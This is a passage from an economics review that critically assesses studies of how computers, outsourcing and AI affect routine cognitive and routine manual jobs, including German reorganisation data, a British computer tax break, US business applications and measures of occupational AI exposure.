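A firm can reduce its routine share by dismissing people, by not replacing those who leave, or by giving its staff different work. To distinguish these, Battisti and colleagues followed the employees of West German firms in a regular government-backed survey. Every three years, the firms reported whether they had delegated decisions, introduced teamwork, set up profit centres (units that calculate their own costs and results) or restructured their departments. They counted how many of these four changes each firm had made. This count measures reorganisation more directly than automation, although firms that reorganised more also invested more in computers.

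Each additional organisational change was associated with a fall of 0.23 percentage points in a firm's routine share over three years (standard error 0.11), compared with an average fall of 1.2 points. Total employment grew slightly more in firms that reorganised, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People who held routine jobs before the reorganisation were no less likely to be working three years later. Their chance of moving to an abstract job, such as technician or consultant, rose by 0.15 percentage points for each change, from an average of 2.9 per cent. About three-quarters of these additional moves were within the same firm. Firms that reorganised also trained more of their staff, and routine workers moved up only where the firm recognised a union.

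Older workers did worse than younger ones. Among routine workers aged 55 to 59, each change reduced the chance of still being employed by 1.3 percentage points. But people over 55 in abstract jobs were affected almost as much, so age seems to have mattered more than whether the job was routine.

Firms choose when to reorganise, and a firm might do so because its prospects have changed. Battisti and colleagues checked this by comparing firms that made at least two changes in a three-year period with firms that made none. Before the reorganisation, the two groups had similar trends in moves from routine to abstract work and in older workers leaving employment, which supports a causal reading. But they count a clerk becoming a data specialist and a machine operator becoming a technician as the same kind of move, so the results cannot show whether one move is easier than the other.

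### A British tax break for computers

In *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do*, Gaggl and Wright study a tax break that comes closest to the earlier invented example, in which software becomes cheaper but machinery does not. From April 2000 to March 2004, small British firms could deduct the full cost of computers, software and communications equipment from their taxable profits in the year of purchase. In practice, a firm qualified if it had no more than 50 employees. Firms just below this limit should otherwise have been much like firms just above it, so the tax break probably caused any sudden difference between them.

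Firms just below the limit spent about £71,000 a year more on software and £13,000 more on hardware, with no clear difference in other investment. Gaggl and Wright found no cluster of firms at 50 employees, as there might have been if some were staying small to qualify. Workers in the eligible firms earned an average of £23 a week more and worked 0.9 hours a week longer.

The next table gives the differences by type of work, with standard errors in brackets. The first column covers the years before the tax break and serves as a check.

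| | Weekly pay, 1997–99 (£) | Weekly pay, 2001–04 (£) | Weekly hours, 2001–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | 10.6 (10.4) | 42.4 (11.6) | 0.53 (0.22) |
| Routine cognitive | 1.3 (4.9) | −8.6 (4.8) | −0.53 (0.31) |
| Routine manual | −6.0 (3.8) | −6.4 (4.7) | −0.11 (0.54) |
| Non-routine manual | −5.4 (4.2) | 4.5 (4.3) | 0.25 (0.35) |

Gaggl and Wright conclude that computers raised demand for non-routine cognitive work, modestly replaced routine cognitive work and left manual work mostly unaffected. Their estimates show a clear gain for non-routine cognitive workers, but a much less clear difference between the two kinds of routine work. While the tax break was in force, the pay losses of routine cognitive and routine manual workers differed by only £2.20 a week, and the standard error of that difference is about £6.70 if the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated.

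The earlier years make the contrast more plausible. Routine manual workers in firms below the limit earned about £6 a week less even before the tax break, so the tax break seems to have changed little for them. Routine cognitive workers went from a gain of £1.30 to a loss of £8.60, but this change of nearly £10 has a standard error of about £7, so it is only suggestive.

The average pay of routine cognitive workers in small firms fell by about 4 per cent. Their hours fell by about 2 per cent, so shorter hours explain less than half of the drop in pay. Some of the rest may reflect changes in who held the jobs. If a firm promotes its best-paid clerk to an analyst's post, the average pay of its clerks falls even though nobody has taken a pay cut. Gaggl and Wright could not separate promotions from hiring and firing, because their pay data came from a sample of individual workers and did not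 show which firms had bought computers.

The differences in pay and hours disappeared after the tax break ended. Larger firms may have caught up, or small firms may have reversed some of their changes. Gaggl and Wright found some evidence for the second explanation but regard the question as open. The results therefore describe the first few years after a firm buys computers, when it may not yet have replaced many of its clerks.

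### The British workplace panel

Sánchez Barrioluengo's own study estimates separate effects for a broader range of employers. It uses a government survey that visited the same British workplaces in 2004 and 2011. The paper gives their number as 989 in one place and 969 in another. In simplified form, the equation is

ΔL_j = α + β · ΔR_j + δ · D_j + γ · X_j + ε_j

ΔL_j is the percentage change in employment or pay at workplace j, and ΔR_j is the change in the percentage of its staff in routine jobs. D_j is how much the workplace's other occupations would have grown at national industry rates, and X_j is a set of controls, including region, public or private ownership and the use of new technology. The pay measure is the share of employees who earn more than the national average for their broad occupation.

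Sánchez Barrioluengo calls ΔR_j the firm's routine exposure, but it measures a change in staffing rather than how much of the work a machine could do. If a factory replaced half its machine operators with robots, its exposure would fall by this measure. A negative β therefore means that workplaces that moved towards routine jobs grew less, not that workplaces that started with many routine jobs lost employment.

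The table shows the estimates of β from a separate regression for each kind of routine work, with all the controls included. Standard errors are in brackets. Industry here means manufacturing, utilities and construction.

| | Routine cognitive | Routine manual |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, all workplaces | 2.6 (1.7) | −0.8 (1.5) |
| Employment, industry | 5.3 (2.0) | −2.4 (2.0) |
| Employment, services | 1.0 (1.0) | −0.1 (1.3) |
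| Pay, all workplaces | −2.0 (2.2) | 2.8 (1.4) |
| Pay, industry | 0.5 (1.1) | 7.1 (1.7) |
| Pay, services | 0.5 (1.1) | 1.2 (1.4) |

Sánchez Barrioluengo concludes that a growing concentration of routine cognitive jobs was associated with stable or higher employment, while routine manual jobs put employment at risk. The employment estimates have the signs this conclusion implies, but across all workplaces neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The two estimates differ by 3.4, with a standard error of about 2.2 if their errors are uncorrelated.

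The clearest negative result for routine manual work comes from workplaces that had not recently introduced or upgraded any technology other than computers. In these workplaces, each extra percentage point of routine manual staff was associated with about 7.0 per cent less employment growth (standard error 3.4), compared with 1.4 per cent more (standard error 0.7) in workplaces that had introduced or upgraded such technology. In the pay results, the routine cognitive estimates for industry and services are identical to the last digit, which is probably a printing error.

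The evidence for a causal claim is weak because the data cover only two survey years and employers chose their own staffing. If a workplace with 40 clerks among its 100 staff closes its warehouse and lays off 20 people, its clerical share rises from 40 to 50 per cent. The closure caused both the fall in employment and the rise in the routine cognitive share. With only two surveys, researchers also cannot check whether the workplaces were already changing in different ways before 2004.

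Sánchez Barrioluengo tries to solve this problem by using the percentage of routine jobs in each broad industry in 1961 as an instrument. But the survey's workplaces fall into only twelve broad industries, so the method mostly compares these industries with one another. The industrial sector contains only three. Between 2004 and 2011, average employment rose by 18 per cent in the manufacturing workplaces and 22 per cent in the utilities, but fell by 5 per cent in construction. The industrial estimates could therefore largely reflect the effect of the financial crisis on construction.

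The instrument may also be weak. Sánchez Barrioluengo reports a first-stage F statistic of 18, above the usual threshold of ten, but the instrument's p-value of 0.010 implies an F of only about 7, unless the two figures use different standard errors. The estimates also seem too large. Taken literally, they imply that an industrial workplace that raised its routine cognitive share by 10 points would have grown by 53 per cent more than one that did not. Estimates without the instrument show a different pattern. Workplaces that moved towards routine manual jobs tended to grow slightly more, while moving towards routine cognitive jobs had almost no relationship with growth.

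The job categories also complicate the comparison. Sánchez Barrioluengo counts skilled trades, such as setting and repairing machines, as routine cognitive, while Cortes and colleagues count repair and production jobs as routine manual. In factories and on building sites, the estimates may therefore mainly compare skilled with less skilled manual workers, rather than office staff with machine operators. The panel also leaves out every workplace that closed before 2011, so if employers with many routine workers were more likely to shut down, it would miss those job losses.

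## New businesses and outsourcing

When a firm contracts out a clerk's job, the work continues at an outside supplier, but surveys of the firm's own staff do not show this. Altindag and colleagues looked for signs of such suppliers among new American businesses. Between 2005 and 2019, applications to start a business rose by 40 per cent, while the proportion that led to a business with employees fell by nearly half. They attribute this to established firms contracting out routine office work to small suppliers nearby. Routine manual work should not have had the same effect, because firms are more likely to automate it, reorganise the plant or buy the product elsewhere.

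### Why firms might contract out structured work

A hospital that employs its own medical coders, who turn patients' records into billing codes, has to recruit and supervise them and deal with whatever goes wrong. A contractor would take over most of this work, and the hospital would only have to check a few results, such as how many records the contractor coded on time and how many claims insurers rejected. Altindag and colleagues call this change "interface compression." It suits structured work because the buyer can describe the results in advance.

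In their model, a firm contracts out a piece of work if

K − [p + G(s)] > 0

where K is the cost of managing the work in-house, p is the supplier's price, and G(s) is the firm's cost of specifying and checking what the supplier does. G falls as the work becomes more structured, which s measures on a scale from 0 to 1. The direct cost of the work is the same either way and drops out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm spends $90,000 a year managing the work in-house. A supplier with 10 clients and overheads of $200,000 charges each client $50,000, made up of $20,000 for overheads and $30,000 for that client's own costs. If checking the supplier costs $80,000 × (1 − s), contracting out is cheaper when s is above 0.5. If better software cuts the cost of checking by a fifth, the cutoff falls to 0.375. The table applies this example to three towns with 800 firms each, where 40 per cent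 of the outsourced work has to be done nearby.

| How structured the work is in the town's firms | Firms contracting out, before | Local suppliers, before | Firms contracting out, after | Local suppliers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 400 | 16 | 500 | 20 |
| Spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 | 500 | 20 | 625 | 25 |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 800 | 32 | 800 | 32 |

Towns with more structured work have more suppliers at any given time, but they do not always gain more suppliers when checking gets cheaper. The third town gains none, because all its firms already contract the work out. This distinction matters because the study measures growth in business applications, while the model's main result on differences between places concerns the number of suppliers. Altindag and colleagues connect the two by assuming that a high routine share means many firms are close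 to the cutoff, but they cannot test this assumption.

The model also leaves out automation as a third option. Work structured enough for a firm to pay for by results is often structured enough for software to do, so the firm may automate it instead of using a clerk or a contractor. Structured work is also easier to supervise in-house, so the argument requires structure to reduce the cost of checking a supplier by more than it reduces the cost of managing employees.

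### Business applications in 722 commuting zones

The main outcome comes from the Census Bureau's count of applications for an Employer Identification Number, a tax number that businesses usually get before they hire employees. Many applicants never hire anyone, so the count measures intentions. In the average commuting zone, annual applications per 100,000 residents fell by 52.7 between 2005 and 2010 and rose by 198.5 between 2010 and 2019.

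Altindag and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point in a place's 2005 routine share was associated with 27.8 more applications per 100,000 residents by 2019 (standard error 6.2). A difference of one standard deviation, or 3.1 points, corresponds to about 86 more applications per 100,000 residents. This estimate uses the merged routine share, which mostly reflects office work, and the instrument based on 1990 industries.

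The effect is consistently positive, but its size is less certain. The estimate is 15.0 without the instrument, 34.2 with an instrument based on 1980 industries, and 48.3 when the control variables enter as quartile groups. Leaving out any single state changes it little. Leaving the insurance industry out of the instrument lowers the estimate to 22.8 and doubles its standard error to 12.6, so it is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. Without the seven most influential industries, the estimate is 19.4, with a standard error of 13.3.

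Population growth is a more basic problem. Altindag and colleagues divide each year's applications by the population in 2000, so a growing town appears to have more applications per resident even if its people apply no more often. If a town had 900 applications per 100,000 residents in 2005 and its population grew by 10 per cent by 2019, the measure would rise by 90, slightly more than the estimated difference between places one standard deviation apart. The regressions compare places within the same state but do not control for population growth. If office towns grew faster than their neighbours, some of the 27.8 reflects that growth.

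### Cognitive and manual work in the same regression

Altindag and colleagues replaced the merged share with separate shares for routine cognitive and routine manual occupations, each with its own instrument, to find out which kind of routine work accounts for the result. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors in brackets. They do not report the covariance between the two coefficients, so the last row gives the smallest and largest possible standard errors of the difference.

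| Additional applications per 100,000 residents | 2005–19 | 2005–10 | 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged routine share | 27.8 (6.2) | 8.9 (4.0) | 19.0 (6.9) |
| Routine cognitive, joint regression | 43.1 (16.8) | 26.1 (6.2) | 16.9 (16.4) |
| Routine manual, joint regression | −5.9 (8.7) | 6.0 (5.0) | −12.0 (6.5) |
| Cognitive minus manual | 49.0 | 20.1 | 28.9 |
| Possible standard error of the difference | 8.1 to 25.5 | 1.2 to 11.2 | 9.9 to 22.9 |

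Over the full period, the difference between the two estimates is probably not due to chance. If their errors are uncorrelated, the difference is 2.6 times its standard error of 18.9. In the worst case, where the errors are perfectly negatively correlated, it is 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. That case is unlikely, because places with a lot of routine office work tend to have less routine manual work, which usually pushes the correlation in the positive direction. For 2010 to 2019 alone, the evidence for a difference is weak.

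The timing fits the theory less well. The effect of the merged share per year barely changed, from 1.8 applications before 2010 to 2.1 after. Altindag and colleagues cite the larger estimate for the later period as evidence that the response built up gradually, but that period is nine years long and the earlier one only five. Their year-by-year estimates do grow, especially after the mid-2010s. For routine cognitive work, the effect per year fell from 5.2 to 1.9 applications. Most of the measured advantage of places with more routine cognitive work arose between 2005 and 2010, when applications were falling nationally. The later estimate is too imprecise to rule out continued growth, but the joint regression does not show it.

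The appendix regressions that enter one kind of routine work at a time add no separate evidence, because they seem to share a single instrument. Two more regressions in the same table, for O*NET's ratings of repetition and of how automated a job is, strengthen that suspicion because they imply the same effect of the instrument on applications, about 26.3. The merged share gives nearly the same figure. The supposed instrument for routine manual work also predicts less of it, when a real one should predict more.

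Altindag and colleagues use two instruments in the joint regression, but the DOT scores behind them probably do not separate routine cognitive from routine manual work. David Dorn's research data page, *Data Access Policy*, has a routine score and a manual score but none for routine manual work alone. Altindag and colleagues took their map of counties to commuting zones from Dorn's site, so their task scores probably come from there too. In that case, the "manual" instrument predicts non-routine physical work such as driving.

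Mislabelled instruments can still separate two effects if they predict the two exposures differently and have no other link with the outcome. The second condition is harder to accept here. It requires that, after the controls, places with a lot of driving and building work in 1990 differed in later business applications only because of their routine jobs. But construction collapsed with the housing market during the study period, and many builders work for themselves, so the collapse could easily have affected applications directly. The estimate of −5.9 is therefore weak evidence that routine manual work had no effect. The evidence for a positive effect of routine cognitive work is stronger, partly because the estimate for the merged share is also positive, but 43.1 is at best a rough estimate of its size.

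### From applications to working businesses

If firms were handing work to new suppliers, some of the applications should have become businesses with employees. The Census Bureau counts new establishments separately from applications. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of new establishments per 100,000 residents, again using the population in 2000, fell by 39.5 in the average place. Each additional point of routine share was associated with a change that was 2.87 higher (standard error 1.51), about a tenth of the effect on applications, so more routine places mostly saw a smaller decline. Nearly all of this difference arose after 2010.

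The count of new establishments goes back far enough to check whether routine places were already doing better before 2005. Altindag and colleagues compare each earlier year with 2005 and find mostly negative coefficients that approach zero as 2005 gets closer. They take this as a sign that routine places had no head start. But if they subtracted the 2005 figure from the earlier one, as they did for later years, the pattern means that entry was already growing faster in routine places. Altindag and colleagues report that separate five-year changes, which avoid this ambiguity, show no stable positive relationship before 2005. The same check can't be done for applications, because that series starts in 2005 in their data.

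Very small businesses became a larger share of establishments in places with more routine work. Each additional point of routine share raised the proportion of establishments with one to four employees by 0.197 percentage points (standard error 0.077) and lowered the proportion with five to 19 by 0.111 (0.046). An increase in small suppliers would produce this pattern, but so would the loss of larger employers. If a town has 1,000 establishments, of which 550 are very small, and 20 of the larger ones close, the proportion of very small ones rises from 55 to 56 per cent even though no new business has opened.

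Altindag and colleagues measured the quality of new businesses with the Startup Cartography Project, which uses registration records to estimate how likely a new company is to achieve high growth, such as by selling shares to the public. Between 2005 and 2016, places with more routine work had no clear increase in quality-adjusted entrepreneurship, and the average quality of their new businesses fell slightly. Altindag and colleagues describe this fall in the text as indistinguishable from zero, but they mark it in their table as significant at the 5 per cent level, and the estimate is about twice its standard error. Average quality differs by more than a quarter of a standard deviation between places one standard deviation apart in routine share.

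The outsourcing theory predicts more small businesses but not better ones, because a supplier only has to take over the management of a task and doesn't need better technology. The same pattern would appear if people who lost office jobs began working for themselves. A laid-off bookkeeper who applies for a tax number and finds a few clients adds to the number of applications and perhaps to the number of very small businesses. This explanation fits the timing of the routine cognitive estimate at least as well, because the effect was strongest in the years that included the Great Recession. When Altindag and colleagues controlled for local exposure to the recession, the merged estimate was almost unchanged at 28.4, but they did not report the same test for the joint regression.

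The two explanations can both be true, as when a firm dismisses its bookkeeper and then buys the same service from her new business. Telling them apart would require data on who owned the new businesses and who their customers were. The results for working businesses, establishment size and quality also use only the merged routine share, so they cannot show whether routine manual work had different effects from routine cognitive work.

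Altindag and colleagues added robot exposure to the regression to check whether the routine share was acting as a proxy for it. The coefficient on the merged routine share fell only from 27.8 to 25.3, so it was not. Controlling for Chinese imports changed the main estimate even less, to 27.7. But robot exposure was also associated with more business applications (coefficient 13.9, standard error 4.1). Robots mainly do routine manual work, so automation of factory work may also have led people to start businesses. Some of the new businesses could be specialist firms that install robots, which Acemoglu and Restrepo found were more common in places with more robot exposure.

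### Industries, side products and contracts

Altindag and colleagues also looked for signs that production had been reorganised. If firms outsource side activities to specialists, a place should have a wider range of industries, and each established firm should carry out fewer activities itself.

They measured the range of industries by counting how many detailed industries had at least one establishment in each commuting zone. Each additional point of routine share was associated with 5.75 more active industries (standard error 0.86). In the joint regression, the coefficient was 7.46 for routine cognitive work (1.81) and −1.59 for routine manual work (1.12). The gap of 9.05 is at least three times its standard error whatever the covariance, so the difference is clearer than the one for applications. It still depends on the same two questionable instruments. The count covers all industries,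 including restaurants and clinics, and one new business can add to it, so a town with a growing population would gain industries even if no firm outsourced any work.

Their evidence that firms became narrower comes from secondary production, meaning output outside an industry's main line, such as repairs by a furniture maker. It fell more in places with more routine cognitive work (−0.0038 per point, standard error 0.0007) and showed no clear relationship with routine manual work (−0.0006, standard error 0.0004). The difference between the two coefficients is statistically significant whatever their covariance.

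But the measure cannot show whether firms gave up their side activities. It multiplies each industry's share of local employment by that industry's national level of secondary production, which is fixed at its 2007 level. Suppose half of a town's workers are in an industry where secondary production is 10 per cent of output and half are in one where it is 2 per cent. The town's figure is 6 per cent, and it would still be 6 per cent if every firm gave up all its side activities. If the first industry shrank to 40 per cent of employment and no firm changed what it made, the figure would fall to 5.2 per cent. The result therefore shows that employment moved towards industries with less secondary production. A local boom in services could cause that, although Altindag and colleagues cite the measure as evidence against a boom.

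Altindag and colleagues also searched contracts that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for terms such as "statement of work" and "service-level agreement". They compared each industry's use of these terms in 2004–06 and 2017–19, and assigned each commuting zone the average change across the industries it had in 2005. Commuting zones with a routine share one standard deviation higher had an average increase in the use of these terms that was about 0.4 percentage points larger.

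In the joint regressions, this shift is associated mainly with routine cognitive work, with a coefficient of 0.00163 (standard error 0.00079) against 0.00010 (0.00038) for routine manual work. If the errors are uncorrelated, the difference is 1.7 times its standard error, which is not significant. Nobody observed where the contracts applied, so the regression in effect tests whether industries with many routine workers changed their contracts more than other industries did. The figures for the 722 places come from a few dozen industry figures, so they are not independent observations. The standard errors are probably too small because they allow only for correlation within states.

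As a check, Altindag and colleagues looked at credit agreements, which have nothing to do with outsourcing, and found no relationship between their length and routine work. Searching the agreements for the same terms would have been a more convincing check, because length cannot show whether the new vocabulary also spread to other kinds of contracts.

They also report that business contracts became shorter relative to credit agreements filed by the same firms. Taken literally, the estimate is a relative decline of 0.012 per cent a year, or about 23 words over 19 years in a contract of 10,000 words. The standard error is also far too small for a yearly trend among documents that vary so much in length. Both the tiny estimate and the small standard error would arise if the regression had no term for a constant difference between the two types of document. The coefficient would then mean that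 business contracts were about a fifth shorter than credit agreements throughout, rather than shrinking. More persuasively, the number of different business partners named in each company's filings rose by nearly 2 per cent a year while the number of contracts stayed flat, as one would expect if companies were spreading work over more suppliers.

Federal purchasing data provide a check that does not depend on public companies. Between 2007 and 2019, the share of US government contracts that specified results instead of procedures rose from 20 to 55 per cent for professional and administrative services, but only from 0.2 to 7 per cent for construction. Altindag and colleagues conclude that structured services changed most, but the share for research and development, one of the least routine services, rose even more than the administrative share, from 12 to 50 per cent.

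### Outsourcing at home and abroad

Older research on trade supports the idea that routine work is easier to buy from an independent firm. Costinot, Oldenski and Rauch (2011), in *Adaptation and the Boundary of Multinational Firms*, scored American industries by how much problem-solving their occupations involve, and treated industries with less of it as more routine. In the less routine industries, a larger share of trade took place between branches of the same multinational. They argue that non-routine work creates problems that nobody foresaw when writing the contract, and that these are easier to settle within one firm. The score does not separate office work from factory work, so it gives no reason to expect routine cognitive and routine manual work to differ. Under this theory, a firm should find it as easy to outsource the stamping of a standard metal part as the processing of a standard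 form.

The difference in the American results would then have to come from where the work can be done. A factory can buy metal parts from another state or country, which creates no local business, whereas some office services have to be provided near the customer. This explanation is reasonable, but Altindag and colleagues do not measure how much of either kind of work has to be local.

*Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing* (Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that technology leads firms to contract out work. It studies the spread of broadband in France, which reached different towns in different years, and finds that connected firms spent more on outsourcing and employed a narrower range of occupations. Unlike the secondary production measure, this shows that individual firms became more specialized. Broadband makes it easier to communicate with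 suppliers, so the finding supports the part of the model in which more firms use suppliers when dealing with them becomes easier.

This comparison is also closer to an experiment than a comparison based on old industries is. In a 2020 draft, Bergeaud and colleagues show that the share of workers in connected towns rose from about 25 per cent in 2000 to 80 per cent in 2003 and 96 per cent at the end of 2005. Population density partly explained which towns were connected first. Once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between towns and for regional trends, the recent growth or decline of local industries explained almost none of the remaining variation in timing.

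The jobs that moved to contractors were not especially routine, however. The draft follows cleaners and IT specialists most closely, and both became more concentrated in firms that specialise in their work. Cleaning is usually classified as non-routine manual work, and most IT work as non-routine cognitive. In both cases, the buyer can tell whether the job was done. An office manager can see that a floor is clean without being able to write down rules for cleaning it. A routine score measures whether someone could write down the steps of a job, but outsourcing seems to depend more on whether a buyer can judge the result, and the two often differ. The rise in results-based contracts for federal research fits this distinction.

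Bergeaud and colleagues also found some evidence that workers in high-skill occupations earned more after moving to a contractor, while those in low-skill occupations earned less. In their draft, they attribute this to high-skill workers choosing to move and low-skill workers having little choice. They count administrative and sales clerks as low-skilled but give no separate estimate for them. Clerks' pay could therefore fall even in a town that keeps its clerical work and gains small businesses.

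Better communication can help distant suppliers as well as local ones. Mayer, Malgouyres and Mazetsonilhac find in *Technology-Induced Trade Shocks* that the same French broadband expansion raised connected firms' imports by around 25 per cent, and by more for capital goods such as machinery. Some of the office work that Altindag and colleagues describe as tied to local buyers could also be done from far away. Medical coding, one of their examples, requires access to patients' records but not to the hospital.

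## How exposure to AI relates to the two kinds of routine work

Unlike the software that replaced clerks, a language model learns from examples and does not need explicit rules. It can summarise a contract or answer an angry customer, both of which count as non-routine cognitive work in the 2003 classification. AI could therefore affect managers and programmers as much as clerks. It could also take over the clerical work that older software did not automate.

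### Four ways to score exposure to AI

One way to measure exposure is to compare patents with job descriptions, as Prytkova and colleagues did for digital technologies. Michael Webb (2020) did this separately for robots, software and AI, using the tasks listed in O*NET. Robot patents were closest to the work of low-skilled occupations, software patents to middle-skilled work and AI patents to highly skilled work. Webb's AI patents predate useful language models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they were an early sign that AI might not affect the same occupations as older software.

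*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes a second method, in which Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked advances in AI to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Occupations that depend on understanding written text score high, and those that depend on stamina score low. The method does not distinguish between uses of an ability, so a clerk who checks forms against a list and a lawyer who interprets a new statute both gain exposure because they need to read well.

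The third method rates tasks one by one. Eloundou and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked human raters and GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task is directly exposed if the model alone could do this, and partly exposed if it would need additional software. The usual score for an occupation is

exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + 0.5 × share of tasks partly exposed

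An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two of them directly exposed and four partly exposed, scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 40 per cent. The average occupation scored 30 per cent when people rated the tasks and 34 per cent when GPT-4 did. The two sets of ratings matched on about two-thirds of tasks. Some of the mismatches were on tasks that existing technology can do, such as making reservations. Many routine cognitive tasks are of this kind, so the ratings are probably least reliable for them.

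The fourth method measures what people use AI for. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes an index of the share of conversations with Claude that concern each O*NET task. The index also separates automation, where Claude carries out the task, from augmentation, where a person works on it with Claude's help. Early adopters are overrepresented among Claude's users, who are not a representative sample of workers.

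These methods rank occupations in broadly similar ways but are not interchangeable. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, used a 2026 language model to rate what share of each occupation's tasks such a model could perform. Among white-collar occupations, this share correlated at 0.80 with the earlier GPT-4 ratings but only 0.48 with observed use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that in European workplaces, workers in occupations one standard deviation higher on the human ratings were 9.3 percentage points more likely to use generative AI, or 4.1 points with controls.

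### AI exposure and the two routine scores

Eloundou and colleagues also ran a regression that includes both routine scores, with AI exposure rather than employment as the outcome. It covers 680 occupations and also includes Webb's three patent scores, the ability-based score, pay and two other measures of automation. The table converts their coefficients into the percentage-point change in exposure associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

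| | Exposure rated by GPT-4 | Exposure rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Routine manual | −11.3 | −11.2 |
| Robot patents | −10.8 | −10.6 |
| Software patents | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| AI patents | 2.4 | 2.0 |

AI exposure is positively related to routine cognitive work and negatively related to routine manual work, and the gap between the two coefficients is more than ten times the largest standard error it could have. Noise in the routine cognitive score is unlikely to have created this gap. Because the two routine scores are positively correlated in O*NET, such noise would narrow the gap by shrinking the positive cognitive coefficient and making the manual one less negative. A merged routine score would combine a positive relationship with a larger negative one and hide both.

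The regression leaves out the scores for non-routine cognitive work, so it does not show that AI exposes clerks more than analysts. Other results from the same study suggest that clerks may not be more exposed. In the human ratings, average exposure was 6 per cent in jobs that need almost no preparation, such as dishwashing, and 47 per cent in jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree. GPT-4's list of the occupations most exposed to a language model without extra software includes correspondence clerks and proofreaders as well as mathematicians and blockchain engineers. Occupations that depend on writing and programming scored higher, but those that depend on science and critical thinking scored lower, so exposure varied within high-skilled work in 2023.

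Gan found a correlation of −0.07 between the AI-capable share of white-collar occupations and their routine task intensity (RTI). Among these occupations, how routine the work is barely predicts how much of it AI can do. But RTI combines the two kinds of routine work, so they could have opposite relationships with AI capability that cancel out, like those in the regression above.

Measures of exposure to automation relate to routine work differently from measures of exposure to AI. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge separately which tasks conventional automation could do and which AI could do, and the automation scores rose strongly with routine task intensity (RTI). *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024) found a negative correlation between its own AI index and Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation, and attributed it to Frey and Osborne's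 focus on routine tasks.

Measures of digital work show the same pattern. *GDPval* (2025), which introduced a test of AI models on real professional tasks, compared each occupation's share of digital tasks with its scores on the O*NET composites. Occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work. The occupations it classed as knowledge work scored near the bottom on routine work.

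*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* concludes that such findings upended the view that new technology mainly replaces routine work. That goes too far for routine cognitive work, which is still positively related to exposure in the only one of these comparisons that includes it as a separate variable. The evidence fits better with AI extending exposure within cognitive work, both to clerical tasks that were too irregular for older software and to professional tasks that counted as safe under the 2003 classification. Whether work is cognitive or manual predicts its exposure to language models well, but whether it is routine predicts this poorly.

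Investors seem to distinguish between kinds of non-routine work too. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures how each firm's share price moved with weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models, then uses employment figures to turn the results for firms and industries into scores for occupations. An occupation one standard deviation higher in non-routine interactive work, such as persuading and instructing, scored 0.16 standard deviations higher, while one with more non-routine analytic work scored 0.17 lower. A share price can rise because AI makes a firm's staff more productive or because the firm needs fewer of them, so these scores do not identify the jobs at risk. But they suggest that a single category for all non-routine cognitive work is too broad.

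### Technologies that save labour and technologies that add to it

High exposure can be good or bad for workers, and the most thorough attempt to tell the two apart uses the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine. They then measured how similar each group of tasks was to breakthrough patents, meaning patents that differed from earlier ones and resembled later ones. Similarity to an occupation's routine tasks counts as exposure to labour-saving technology, and similarity to its non-routine tasks counts as exposure to labour-augmenting technology. Because industries develop different patents in different years, they could compare people in the same occupation whose industries received new technology at different times.

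They linked these scores to American earnings records from 1978 to 2016. Exposure to labour-saving technology reduced employment and lowered the later earnings of people who had held the exposed jobs, including those who moved elsewhere. More than half of the earnings loss came from a greater chance of losing a job and taking a large pay cut. The losses occurred in both manufacturing and services, and in occupations that emphasise manual skills as well as those that emphasise cognitive ones. Most wage studies cannot separate office workers from machine operators, so this is useful evidence that technology lowered earnings in both groups. However, it does not compare routine cognitive and routine manual work directly.

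Labour-augmenting technology increased employment and total wages in the occupations exposed to it. But people already working in those occupations earned slightly less afterwards, while newcomers earned more. The losses were largest among older and better-paid workers, probably because the technology made part of their experience obsolete.

Kogan and colleagues' labels worked for this period, since employment fell where technology resembled routine tasks and rose where it resembled non-routine ones. The labels may not work for generative AI. A patent for a system that drafts legal arguments resembles a lawyer's non-routine tasks, so the method would classify it as labour-augmenting even if law firms hired fewer lawyers because of it.

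### Why two kinds of clerk fared differently

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation also depends on which tasks remain. Their main example is accounting clerks and stock and inventory clerks, who both did a lot of rule-based work on information in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks compiled inventories and computed prices. Computers took over many of these tasks in both jobs, but the results were almost opposite.

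| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

For accounting clerks, computers mostly removed the easier part of the job. The remaining work was solving problems and making decisions, which requires training, so fewer people were qualified and those who were could earn more. For inventory clerks, automation removed the tasks that needed expertise. That left counting, stocking and weighing goods, which most adults can learn quickly, so more people could enter the occupation and pay fell.

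To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson compared the task descriptions of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018 and identified which tasks had been dropped or added. They scored each task's expertise from its vocabulary, counting a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary text and belongs to a particular field. Occupations whose expertise requirements rose tended to gain in pay and lose employment, and those whose requirements fell did the reverse. The wider test matters because the two clerical jobs differ in other ways. For instance, the growth of online shopping must have increased demand for people to stock warehouses.

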